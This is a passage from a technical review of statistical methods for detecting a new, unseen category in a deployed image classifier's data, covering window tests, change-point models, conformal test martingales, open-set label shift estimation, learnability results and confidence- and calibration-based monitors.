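The constants are values from the normal distribution for a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. The formula gives about 126 images at p = 10%, about 2,600 at p = 2% and about 10,000 at p = 1%.

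The number of images, n, grows roughly as 1/p², where p is the share. The gap between the two flag rates is proportional to p, and the formula divides by the square of that gap, so halving p roughly quadruples n. The scaling is inexact because the flag rate also becomes more variable as p rises. Reducing p from 10% to 2% multiplies n by about 21, rather than the 25 that exact 1/p² scaling would give.

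A better score lowers n, but no score can detect scooters in a window that contains none. At p = 1%, a window of 20 images has a 0.99^20, or 82%, chance of containing no scooters, and any alarm in such a window is false. Even a perfect score therefore has a power of at most 22% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Error in the baseline also limits detection. The 5% flag rate is estimated from 10,000 baseline images, which gives it a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. At p = 2% this error hardly matters, because the flag rate rises by 1.1 points. At p = 0.2% the rise is only 0.11 points, half the standard error, and the operator needs more baseline images because collecting more production images does not reduce that error.

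### Why repeated tests go wrong

These sample sizes are for a single test, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each repeated test. In an example from *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers*, a stream of 100 values is split into five separate windows of 20. Testing each window at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, chance of at least one false alarm.

The 81 overlapping tests in the simulation described earlier had only the same 23% chance of producing any false alarm, because their samples share most of their data and the tests tend to be wrong together. The average run had about four false alarms, as a 5% error rate predicts, but they were concentrated in fewer than a quarter of the runs, with about 18 in each. Tightening the level of each test to 0.5% reduced the chance of any false alarm to 3.6%. This correction is workable for a stream of known length, but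 a deployed camera's stream has no planned end, and a fixed level will eventually produce a false alarm if the tests go on long enough.

### Change-point models, step by step

In 2012, Gordon Ross and Niall Adams published a method, called a change-point model, that builds the repetition into the test. Both 2020 IBM papers rely on it. Its input is a sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on, such as one confidence score per image.

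1. Collect a start-up sample, which in the IBM papers is 25 values.
2. When value number t arrives, consider every point k at which the history could be cut in two.
3. At each cut, run a two-sample test on the values up to k and the values after k. Normalise the results so that uneven cuts are comparable.
4. Keep the largest result, W_t. The cut that produced it is the best estimate of when the change happened.
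5. Raise an alarm if W_t exceeds a threshold h_t. Otherwise wait for the next value and return to step 2.

The search works because the samples on either side of a cut differ most when the cut falls at the true change. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* illustrates this with the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared differences between two distributions instead of taking the largest difference. The statistic is 53.4 at the correct cut and 16.7 at a wrong one.

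A fixed window can't adjust its cut in this way. Suppose scooters replaced all other traffic ten values ago. A 40-value window split in half compares 20 old values with a mixture of ten old and ten new ones, while the change-point model can compare the ten new values with everything before them. The model is less suited to a slow rise in scooters, because nearly every cut then has scooters on both sides.

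Picking the largest of many results makes a large W_t likely even when nothing has changed. Ross and Adams therefore set the thresholds by simulating unchanged data, so that for every t

P(W_t > h_t | no change and no earlier alarm) = α

The thresholds rise with t, since a longer history offers more places to cut and so more chances of a large result.

### Five per cent of what?

The α in that condition is the chance of a false alarm at each new value, given that none has occurred so far. With α = 0.05, a false alarm would come after 20 tested values on average. An operator who wants a 5% chance over a whole stream of 1,000 values needs a much smaller rate a, which satisfies

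1 − (1 − a)^1000 = 0.05

The solution is a ≈ 0.00005, so the average run length (the average number of values before a false alarm) is 1/a, or about 19,500.

The IBM papers blur this distinction. Both use α = 0.05 in the per-value condition, but Ackerman and colleagues then compare it with the proportion of streams that had any false alarm during the 1,000 images before the new digit. At 5% per value, practically every stream would have had one. They measured rates of roughly 5% to 10%, so their thresholds must correspond to an average run of about 10,000 to 20,000 images. The results for the animal and plant streams also imply a rate well below 5% per value. Each stream has 35 tests before the new category arrives, so at 5% per test, 83% of the streams would have had a false alarm, but the paper reports none. Anyone reusing the method should choose the average run length directly and ignore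 the 0.05.

An average run of 19,500 images before a false alarm may still be too short. If a camera records 10,000 road users a day, the detector would raise a false alarm about every two days, with a 40% chance of one on the first day. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add that any detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm if nothing changes. A detector can also have an average run of 19,500 and still often raise false alarms early, for example if it raises one almost immediately half the time and otherwise runs for 39,000 images.

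### Conformal test martingales

Some detectors keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however long they run. The best-known are conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. They treat detection as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

The detector starts with a wealth of 1 and ranks each new image's score among the scores seen so far. The rank r is the fraction of those scores that are lower, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + η(r − ½), where the detector must set η before the image arrives. With η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a rank of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. When ranks are evenly spread, the average factor is 1, so the detector cannot expect to profit from the bet.

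By Ville's inequality (1939), wealth built from fair bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For α = 5%, the alarm therefore goes off when the wealth reaches 20. If a street turned into a scooter-only lane and every scooter had a rank of 0.9, nine images would trigger the alarm, because 1.4^9 is 20.7.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021), an early application, used these martingales to decide when a model needs retraining. In one experiment on wine-quality data, three of them began to rise soon after the change and reached about 10^70. Two weaknesses that have since become clear matter for detecting new categories.

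A new category can contaminate the reference data. In the original method, each new score joins the pool against which later scores are ranked, so the evidence for a new category weakens as more of its images arrive. Suppose scooters score higher than all other road users. The first scooter after 1,000 ordinary images has a rank near 1. After another 1,000 scooters, the next one has an average rank of only 0.75, because half the pool now consists of scooters.

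Ranking against a fixed baseline avoids this, but then the ranks are no longer exactly uniform, because the baseline is only a sample. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a remedy that Shaer and colleagues proposed earlier in the year. Each bet pays a tax proportional to ε, the possible error in the baseline distribution. In the simplest version

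ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of baseline images and δ the chance that the true error is larger. The overall false-alarm probability is then at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 9.75% if both are 5%.

The tax means that very small shares of a new category go undetected. With n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, ε is 0.0136, so a bet on rising scores gains only if the average rank exceeds about 0.5136. If scooters outrank every known road user and make up a share p of traffic, they raise the average from 0.5 to 0.5 + p/2. They must make up about 2.7% of traffic before this version is more likely to detect them than to raise a false alarm. With 100,000 baseline images, the required share falls to 0.9%, and error bands that vary with the rank may lower it further. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the baseline fixed, but bases its bets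 on the actual distribution of ranks against a finite sample.

The other weakness is that the detector responds slowly after a long quiet period. A detector that keeps betting before the change tends to lose wealth, and it has to win all of it back before it can raise an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. Their remedy, which Liu, Prinster and Orabona reached independently in a different form, is to start a new bettor at every time step with a small share of the initial wealth, so that the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. In one simulation by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, restarting cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350.

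With restarts, the delay after T quiet images is approximately

ln T / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the scores are after the change from before. For the score that flags 60% of scooters and 5% of everyone else, D is about 0.0012 at p = 2% and 0.025 at p = 10%. After 10,000 quiet images the delay is therefore about 7,700 images at 2% and 375 at 10%. At small shares D shrinks roughly as p², so the 1/p² rule holds here too. After a million quiet images, the delay at 2% rises only to about 11,600. These figures leave out smaller terms, but they show the cost of watching indefinitely, since a single test at p = 2% needed 2,600 images. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that some growth with ln T is unavoidable for any detector that limits its lifetime chance of a false alarm.

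Their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales after 4,000 to 8,000 samples with no shift, on synthetic data and on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs. The photographs test covariate shift, so the result is only indirect evidence about new categories. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted martingales to try to distinguish kinds of shift. These adapt to mild changes in the inputs, such as those from a first snowfall, but still raise an alarm for inputs far outside the training data. Whether scooters count as far outside again depends on the score.

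### When the size of the new class can be estimated

An alarm from any of these tests shows only that the production data has changed, and ordinary label shift can trigger it. An operator needs assumptions about what has stayed the same to determine whether there is a new category and how large it is.

Garg and colleagues introduced open-set label shift, a setting in which one new category appears and the known categories may change in frequency but not in appearance. The available data are labelled images of the known categories and unlabelled images from production. If the share of every category in production were known, one could recover the new category's distribution by subtracting each known category's distribution, weighted by its share, from the production distribution and rescaling the remainder.

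Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that the data can't supply these shares by moving part of the old categories into the new one. Let π_new be the true new-class share and choose any ρ between 0 and 1. Multiply every old category's share by ρ and set

π*_new = 1 − ρ(1 − π_new)

Multiplying the share of ordinary images by a factor ρ below 1, and assigning the images this frees up to the new category, leaves the production distribution unchanged. For example, suppose traffic is 90% ordinary and 10% scooters. With ρ = 8/9, the same images are consistent with 80% ordinary traffic and a 20% "new category" made up of equal parts scooters and ordinary road users. No amount of unlabelled data can rule out the second description.

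The share of a new category can be calculated under an assumption about where that category does not appear. The easiest version to use, which Garg and colleagues call strong positivity, is that each known category has some region of typical images that contains no images of any other category, known or new. Suppose 10% of baseline pedestrian images fall in such a region, and 4.5% of all production images do. Pedestrians must then make up 45% of production images. If the same calculation gives 45% for cyclists, and there are no other known categories, the remaining 10% must be new. For this same street, ordinary label-shift correction reported a rise in the share of pedestrians when it had fallen.

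They also prove that a weaker condition is necessary, namely that some region contains no new-category images but still allows the known categories to be told apart statistically. This condition is not sufficient, because two such regions can lead to different answers. A second sufficient condition, separability, requires that the new category never appears where known images do.

Estimating the share of each known category separately works poorly when there are many categories, because the errors add up and the remainder left for the new category comes out much too small. PULSE, the method Garg and colleagues propose, first estimates the proportions of the known categories relative to one another, reweights the training data to match, and then makes a single estimate of the new category's share against all the known ones together. In their tests, this estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points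 on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, while separate estimates were off by 3.6 and 29.8 points. But the new categories made up between 22% and 64% of production in the main experiments, and an error of 7.8 points would hide a share of 2%.

PULSE uses the classifier's own confidence to find its pure regions. The theory assumes that above some confidence threshold, every image the classifier labels "pedestrian" really shows one. A scooter rider whose board is hidden behind a parked car violates this assumption if the classifier labels the rider a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.99. If many riders look like that, the method counts them as pedestrians and underestimates how common the new category is.

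Liu, Liu and colleagues replace the pure regions with a model of how the categories relate to one another. If f₀(x) is the distribution of images in one known category, every other category, including the new one, must have the form

f_k(x) = f₀(x) · exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a fixed description of the image, and the authors suggest using the embedding from a pretrained network. The numbers α_k and β_k are unknown, and f₀ can have any shape. New and known categories may now overlap everywhere, and the model still has only one solution as long as the categories have different β_k and the new one is present. The method also gives confidence intervals for the shares, which the authors believe are the first valid ones in this setting.

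In tests on simulated data that fit the model exactly, with a new-class share of 40%, the 95% interval contained the true share in about 94% to 95% of runs. The typical error was 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. On a table of mobile-phone features, with the most expensive phones as the new category and a true share of again 40%, the method's estimate was 41.4%, with an interval of 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE's estimate of 38.8% was just as close, but its estimates for the known categories were far off, including 36.8% for one that made up 20%.

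None of these experiments used images, and nobody can check the form assumed for a category that has no labelled examples. The theory also requires the new-class share to be above zero, so the intervals can describe how large a new category is once it has appeared, but they can't test whether one has appeared. They are least reliable when the share is smallest.

Both approaches assume that known road users still look the same. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that conditions that are sufficient under label shift no longer are when the known categories also change in appearance. If scooters first appear in the same week as snow, the estimate of the new category may include some snow-covered pedestrians.

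### What a detector can learn before deployment

These estimates use unlabelled production images, some of which show the new category. Developers of many detectors for single images instead fix the detection rule in advance, using only images of known categories, and expect it to work on any image that arrives later. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues began a formal study of when this is possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended that study.

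The formal setup is a set of possible worlds, each with its own known categories and its own new one. An algorithm receives n labelled images of the known categories from one of these worlds and produces a rule. Detection is learnable if the rule's expected error comes within ε(n) of the best achievable in every world, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Unlike ordinary classification, detection of new categories can't meet this standard without restrictions on the data.

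Detection is not learnable if the set of possible worlds includes every conceivable one, because known and new images overlap in some of them. For example, some scooter riders look just like pedestrians. Whether a rule should label such an image "pedestrian" or "new" depends on which of the two is more common in production, and the training images contain no information about that. Measuring performance by AUROC instead of error removes the dependence on the new-class share, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for AUROC.

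Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the family of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, and some rules can accept infinitely many different images as known. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is normally what makes learning possible. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem is little reassurance in practice.

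Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result. They drop the limits on the family of rules and let the algorithm use as many training images as it needs, with no maximum fixed in advance. Detection is still impossible if the only assumption is that known and new categories do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. This is because any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the algorithm cannot determine from those images whether a gap contains scooters or more pedestrians.

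They also show that if the new-class share is p, no method can guarantee an expected error below p(1 − p) in all such worlds. At p = 10%, this limit is 9%. A rule that never flags anything has an error of 10%, so no method can guarantee an improvement of more than one percentage point over it.

Further assumptions make the problem learnable again. The simplest is a gap, meaning that every new image lies more than a known distance τ from every known one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts a new image, and it wrongly flags fewer known ones as the training images cover more of the space. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results, all for cases where known and new categories do not overlap.

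| Further assumption | Learnable with no fixed limit on training images? | Learnable with a limit set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Gap of more than τ between known and new images | Yes | Yes, if the known images lie in a region of limited size |
| Known or new images have a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, if the known images lie in a region of limited size |
| Known images fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
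| Known images fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Smoothness is the most interesting assumption for scooters because it doesn't require a fixed gap between new and known images. If new images have a smooth density, few of them can lie very close to known ones. Fang and colleagues left open the case of new categories close to known ones, and this result answers part of that question. It still excludes overlap, so it doesn't cover scooter riders who are indistinguishable from pedestrians.

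Fang and colleagues give another condition for the case where developers consider only a finite number of known datasets. A single rule must be nearly the best possible both on the known images and for every new category that might accompany them. This condition is necessary and sufficient if the images lie in a bounded space. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. *GradPCA* (2025) proves the related result that, for given known data, any fixed detector does no better than guessing on some distribution of new images. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) connects the problem to research from the 1980s on learning a category from positive examples alone.

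Overlap does less harm to window tests, which need only a difference between the two distributions of scores.

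## Experiments that watch the classifier's confidence

Using confidence as the score in a window test takes no extra computation, because every classifier already produces it. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues built a monitor at IBM that works this way. The operator first runs the classifier on the baseline images and stores its confidence in the label it chose for each one. After deployment, the monitor collects the same confidences for the images in a production window and compares the two sets. It can use a t-test, which compares the two averages relative to the spread of the values, or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distributions. If the difference is significant, the monitor warns the operator.

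The monitor needs no labels, and it doesn't need the images once the classifier has run. The test responds only to a change in confidence from the baseline, so the confidences don't have to be accurate probabilities. A classifier that is always overconfident is just as overconfident on the baseline. The test does have to detect both increases and decreases, since confidence on a new class can be higher or lower than on the known ones.

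The method is still in routine use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring for medical systems, describes tracking confidence as lightweight and suitable for real-time use. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) includes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of recent classifier scores against a frozen reference, which it treats as a well-understood tool rather than its own contribution. An alternative called KSWIN compares the newest scores in a window with older ones from the same window, so if scooters appeared gradually, both groups would soon include them and the test could miss the change.

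### The smallest shares detected

Ackerman, Raz and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST (70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and 887,000 Lending Club loan records, for which the classifier had to predict one of seven loan grades. They held out each class in turn and counted a share as detected if at least half of the simulations raised an alarm.

| Data and classifier | Accuracy | Smallest share detected, across held-out classes | Average |
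|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92% | 2% to 7% | 4% |
| MNIST, neural network | 99% | 1% to 2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 75% | 6% to 14%, with "car" never detected | 8.4%, leaving out "car" |
| Loan records, random forest | Not stated | 1% to 3% | 1.6% |

The shares are upper bounds in whole percentages, so "1%" means 1% or less. With the neural network on MNIST, the required share was 1% for nine of the ten digits and 2% for the digit 4. With logistic regression, a much simpler model that weighs each pixel separately, it was 2% for the digit 1 and 7% for the digit 7.

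Detecting a new digit at a share of 1% takes a large window. Suppose confidence averages 0.99 on known digits and 0.75 on the new one. A 1% share then lowers the average by 0.0024. If the confidences in the window have a standard deviation of 0.05, a t-test on 2,000 images will detect that drop about half the time, which is just enough for the share to count as detected. On 200 images, it will detect the drop about one time in ten.

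Ackerman, Raz and colleagues suggest that the weaker classifier did worse because a less accurate model's confidence is noisier, which hides the change. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the new digit would need a share of 4% to stand out as clearly. That is four times the original share, roughly the ratio they found on MNIST. They add that a classifier guessing at random would probably never trigger the monitor. This is a problem for operators because the monitor is least sensitive on the weakest classifiers, which most need monitoring.

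### One pooled test, or one per label?

The monitor can pool all the confidences or run a separate test for each predicted label, comparing, say, today's "pedestrian" confidences with those in the baseline. In the IBM experiments, the pooled test usually did at least as well as the best separate test, and it often raised an alarm when none of the separate tests did. This might be surprising, because scooters probably end up under one or two labels, which would favor separate tests. The researchers attribute the result to small changes under several labels adding up. Splitting the window also leaves fewer images for each test. In some cases, though, the test for a single label gave the earlier warning.

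Pooling has a weakness that could not show up in these simulations, because they kept the known classes in fixed proportions. Suppose confidence averages 0.98 on pedestrians and 0.90 on cyclists. If cyclists rise from 10% to 30% of traffic on a sunny Sunday and pedestrians fall by the same amount, the pooled average drops by 0.016. That is almost seven times the drop caused by the new digit in the example above, even though no new category has appeared. The shift would barely affect a test within each predicted label, so an operator whose traffic mix varies from day to day has a reason to run both the pooled and the per-label tests.

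An even simpler method is to count the predicted labels and ignore confidence. If the classifier labels most scooters "pedestrian", the number of "pedestrian" predictions should rise. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues applied several standard outlier rules to such counts and concluded that false alarms made the approach useless. Every rule flagged at least one class when no new class was present. On MNIST with the digit 0 held out, all of them flagged the digit 1.

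That verdict is too harsh on label counts in general. The rules compared the classes with one another, and 1 is the most common digit in MNIST. A fairer test would compare each day's counts with the baseline counts. The researchers concede that an operator could tune the rules this way, but object that the operator would need to know how common each class should be. This objection is stronger on a street, where the mix changes by the hour, than in a factory with a fixed production plan. In one CIFAR-10 example, a new class at 15% caused more images to be labelled "car", but it also shifted the confidences.

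### Why a new class can look familiar

Ackerman, Raz and colleagues found that a classifier often gave objects from a held-out class a wrong label with high confidence, though it might be expected to be less sure of objects it has never seen. They offer two explanations.

One is a "default" class that the model picks when nothing else fits. Suppose the confidence in class c for an image d is the sum of two parts:

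p(c | d) = p_learned(c | d) + p_prior(c | d)

Each class's score has a learned part, which comes from the evidence in the image, and a prior part, which is a fixed bias towards some classes. If the learned part is about the same for every class when an image is unfamiliar, the prior part determines the prediction. A strong enough bias towards one class would then make the classifier assign most unfamiliar images to that class with high confidence.

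Later work by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, partly supports this. They tested networks on eight datasets with altered or unusual inputs, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant, which was roughly the best guess possible without the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. They trace this to the network's inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals, so the fixed terms added at each layer dominate the output.

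Networks do have a default, but it is usually unconfident. In CIFAR-10 with one class held out, the other nine are equally common, so the default gives each a probability of 0.11. If a new class pushed the network towards this default, confidence would collapse and any test would detect it. The default-class account can explain which label a new object gets, but it explains high confidence only if the training labels were badly unbalanced. Kang and colleagues also studied inputs whose correct label was still on the list, and found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

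The other, geometric explanation is that a new class may fall inside the region the classifier assigns to a known one. Softmax confidence measures an image's distance from the boundary between labels, not its distance from the training data. With two labels, confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If the raw scores grow in proportion to distance, an image three times as far from the boundary has a gap of 6 and a confidence of 0.998, even if no training image is near it.

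Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common family of networks can be highly confident about inputs far from the training data. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so a network built from them applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor moves it into a region where the same linear function applies however much further the input is scaled. Further scaling then pushes the confidence towards 1, and rescaling the softmax output does not prevent this. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel brightness is bounded.

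For images, the opposite failure is more common, and the new object lands too close to the known ones. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, separated the two causes. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on one of five image collections and tested whether it could recognise images from the other four as unfamiliar. A confidence-based score had an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score based on how densely the training images filled the embedding space around the test image reached 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference mainly to new images that lay far from the training data but on the confident side of a boundary. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where the embeddings of new images coincided with those of known images. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, overlap accounted for 10.7 points. The split depends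 on how well the density score was tuned, since any error in it counts as overlap.

The most likely reason the monitor never detected cars is that their features overlap with those of trucks. A network that has learned trucks but not cars may recognise a truck by its wheels, windows and painted metal, which a car also has. The car's embedding would then fall among those of trucks, and the network would be about as confident as it is with a truck. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues do not report which labels the cars received, so this is a guess. It also doesn't fully explain the result, because the pooled test compares cars with all nine known classes. But a classifier that is right 75% of the time varies so widely in its confidence on known images that cars could easily blend in. Pearce and colleagues tested unrelated collections, which are easier to detect than a held-out class from the same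 collection, so overlap probably matters even more for cars than their figures suggest.

### Streams of handwritten digits

A test on a fixed window shows whether a given share of the new digit can be detected, but not how soon. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues used streams of 2,000 confidences from logistic regression models on MNIST, with the new digit arriving halfway through on one of the eight schedules described earlier. They ran 50 repetitions for each combination of schedule and held-out digit, using eight digits, for a total of 3,200 streams per detector. They left out the digits 3 and 7 for technical reasons. These two had been the hardest to detect with logistic regression in the window test, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would have been with all ten digits.

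The experiments compared two versions of the change-point model, which searches for the best place to split the stream in two and corrects for repeated testing. The Student version tests for a change in average confidence, and the Cramér–von Mises version tests for any change in the distribution. The target false-alarm rate was 5%. The Cramér–von Mises version came close to it, but the Student version raised a false alarm in about 10% of streams, probably because its thresholds assume bell-shaped data, while confidences cluster just below 1.

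Two naive methods used ordinary t-tests without correction. One compared each batch of 20 with the first batch. The other tried every possible cut at each step, as the change-point model does, but kept the usual 5% threshold. Both had false-alarm rates far above 5%, and the second almost always raised an alarm before the new digit arrived.

Ackerman, Raz and colleagues ran the same four methods on a related stream, in which the digit 0 was missing from training and small photographs from CIFAR-10 arrived in place of a new digit. Comparing every batch with the first gave false alarms in 58% of 300 runs. Forty-nine independent tests at the 5% level would give false alarms in 92% of runs, but these tests were not independent because they all used the first batch. The method that tested every cut had no false alarms and detected the photographs very late, which contradicts the digit study. Uncorrected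 tests at every cut should produce many false alarms, so the digit study's result is more believable.

The photograph experiment also shows that a detector can raise a correct alarm but give the wrong start time for the change. The Cramér–von Mises version raised an early alarm in only 0.3% of runs, but in 8.7% it dated the change to before the photographs arrived. For the Student version, the figures were 15.7% and 24.7%.

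Outright misses were rare in the digit streams. They were most common when the new digit appeared at a constant 25%, and when it made up half of the stream for 15 batches and then vanished. Detection was slowest with the gradual schedules, especially the slow ramp, and fastest with a sudden, complete replacement. These results confirm that small or brief arrivals are harder to detect, even with digits, which are among the easiest images to classify.

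An operator can't tell from an alarm alone what has changed, so Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues added a step that picks out images to look at. It estimates the density of confidence values before and after the estimated change, finds the ranges where the density rose significantly, and shows up to ten images from those ranges. The ranges can be near 1 as well as near 0, because these models were sometimes more confident about the unseen digit than about the digits they were trained on.

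In many of the schedules, an average of 60% or more of the images shown were the new digit. A high share is expected after a sudden and complete replacement, since nearly every image after the change is a new digit. The selection is more useful on the gradual schedules, where random picks would contain fewer new digits. In every schedule, the chosen images contained a higher proportion of new digits than the stream did. A person who sees six unfamiliar digits among ten pictures will understand the problem at once. However, the alarm comes later, because the detector waits until it has at least one image to show.

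### Watching calibration needs labels

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. A new category should break calibration even when confidence stays the same, because every label the classifier gives to images of that category is wrong. Measuring calibration would therefore catch the missed cars.

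Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, built a monitor for this purpose. It handles two-way decisions, such as vehicle or animal. For every image it takes the predicted probability p that the image shows a vehicle, and compares it with a less extreme version:

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = ½, a predicted probability of 0.95 that an image shows a vehicle becomes 0.81. The monitor divides the adjusted probability of the true answer by the original one and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total that can't fall below zero. It adds ln(0.81 / 0.95), or about −0.16, if the image shows a vehicle, and ln(0.19 / 0.05), or about +1.3, if it shows an animal. One confident mistake therefore outweighs eight confident successes. When the total crosses a limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

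Franck and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with birds and aeroplanes held out of training. The first 3,500 images contained neither. From image 3,501 on, half the images were birds or aeroplanes, and the alarm went off at image 3,533, after about 16 of them. The alarm limit allowed a false-alarm probability of only 1 in 100,000 at each image. This was a single run in which the new objects appeared suddenly and made up a large share of the stream, and Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay if new objects appear only occasionally. They also had to correct the network's probabilities beforehand. In the network trained on all ten classes, images with a raw "vehicle" score of 0.99 were actually vehicles only about 66% of the time.

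The method needs labels because the formula uses the true answer for every image. An operator who labels a random 1% of production would need about 3,300 images to get the 33 labelled ones this example required. A person labelling road users will also notice an electric scooter without any statistics. Calibration monitoring makes most sense where the true answers become available without extra labelling, for instance when a later inspection shows whether a part was faulty.

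Some tools estimate accuracy from confidence alone, which assumes the classifier is still calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates break when the relation between inputs and correct labels changes, and that checking calibration requires occasional labels. Suppose confidence averages 0.95 on known road users, matching the classifier's accuracy on them, and 0.90 on scooters, a new category it always gets wrong. If scooters make up 10% of traffic, the estimate falls from 95% to 94.5%, while true accuracy drops to 85.5%. A window test might well detect that half-point fall in confidence, but the size of the fall is almost no help in judging how much accuracy has dropped.

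### Small images, old networks and newer tests

Digits of 28 by 28 pixels and photographs of 32 by 32 lack most of the detail a street camera records. The IBM network for CIFAR-10 was also weak, with an accuracy of 75%, compared with 93.5% for the ResNet-18 that Pearce and colleagues trained on the same dataset. If stronger classifiers make better detectors, a current network should detect smaller shares of new-class images than the IBM network did. But the evidence for that rule comes mostly from handwritten digits, where a new class is unlikely to resemble an old one.

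Recent window tests have mostly examined other kinds of change. Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, tried three types of network, including a small vision transformer, but still used MNIST, tested the networks' inner signals instead of confidence, and changed the images by inverting them or adding noise. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, used modern networks on aerial photographs, with windows of 16 to 64 images. They generally detected more with larger windows. But they compared embeddings and kept only the classes that the old and new collections shared.

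The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026), which trained networks to recognise broad categories and then tested them on kinds missing from training, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle. The broad label is still correct for these images, as "person" is for a scooter rider, so this is a milder case than a wholly new category. On 25 broad categories from ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Two newer designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, lost about as much accuracy but less confidence. Across all the paper's tests, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points and confidence by 2 to 16.

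They also blurred, darkened and otherwise damaged familiar images until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unfamiliar kinds. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged images, compared with 9.9 on the unfamiliar kinds. A confidence monitor on a street camera may therefore react more strongly to a dirty lens than to a new vehicle that causes just as many errors. Pretraining the network on ImageNet helped somewhat, increasing the drop in confidence on the 25 categories from 11.2 points to 14.5.

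Models that match images to text have a similar problem. *Segmentation Assisted Incremental Test Time Adaptation in an Open World* (2025) plots CLIP's confidence on seen and unseen classes and finds that the two distributions overlap heavily.

A window test can make up for a weak score, but only with many more images. At a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, Su and colleagues caught 12% to 16% of the unfamiliar ones on their ImageNet tests. Assuming a catch rate of 14%, the sample-size formula used earlier for scooters gives about 50 images if everything in production is new, and about 3,800 if the new kind makes up 10%. The better score in the scooter example needed 126. On photographs of plants and animals, the same threshold caught only 6% of the images of unseen species. Counting these flags would then require roughly 300,000 images to detect a 10% share, which is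 a month of pictures from a camera that records 10,000 a day. A test that used the whole distribution of confidence could need fewer images.

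## Experiments that compare embeddings

A classifier computes its confidence from the embedding and discards most of the embedding's information on the way. The last layer turns an embedding h into one raw score for each label k:

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

Training fixes the weights w_k and the offset b_k. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, and six scores have five independent differences. The embedding in the scooter classifier that Apurv and colleagues built has 1,280 entries, so confidence responds to movement in at most five of 1,280 directions. A scooter might lie far from every known road user in one of the other 1,275 directions and still get the same 0.98 for "pedestrian" as a real pedestrian. A test on embeddings could detect that difference.

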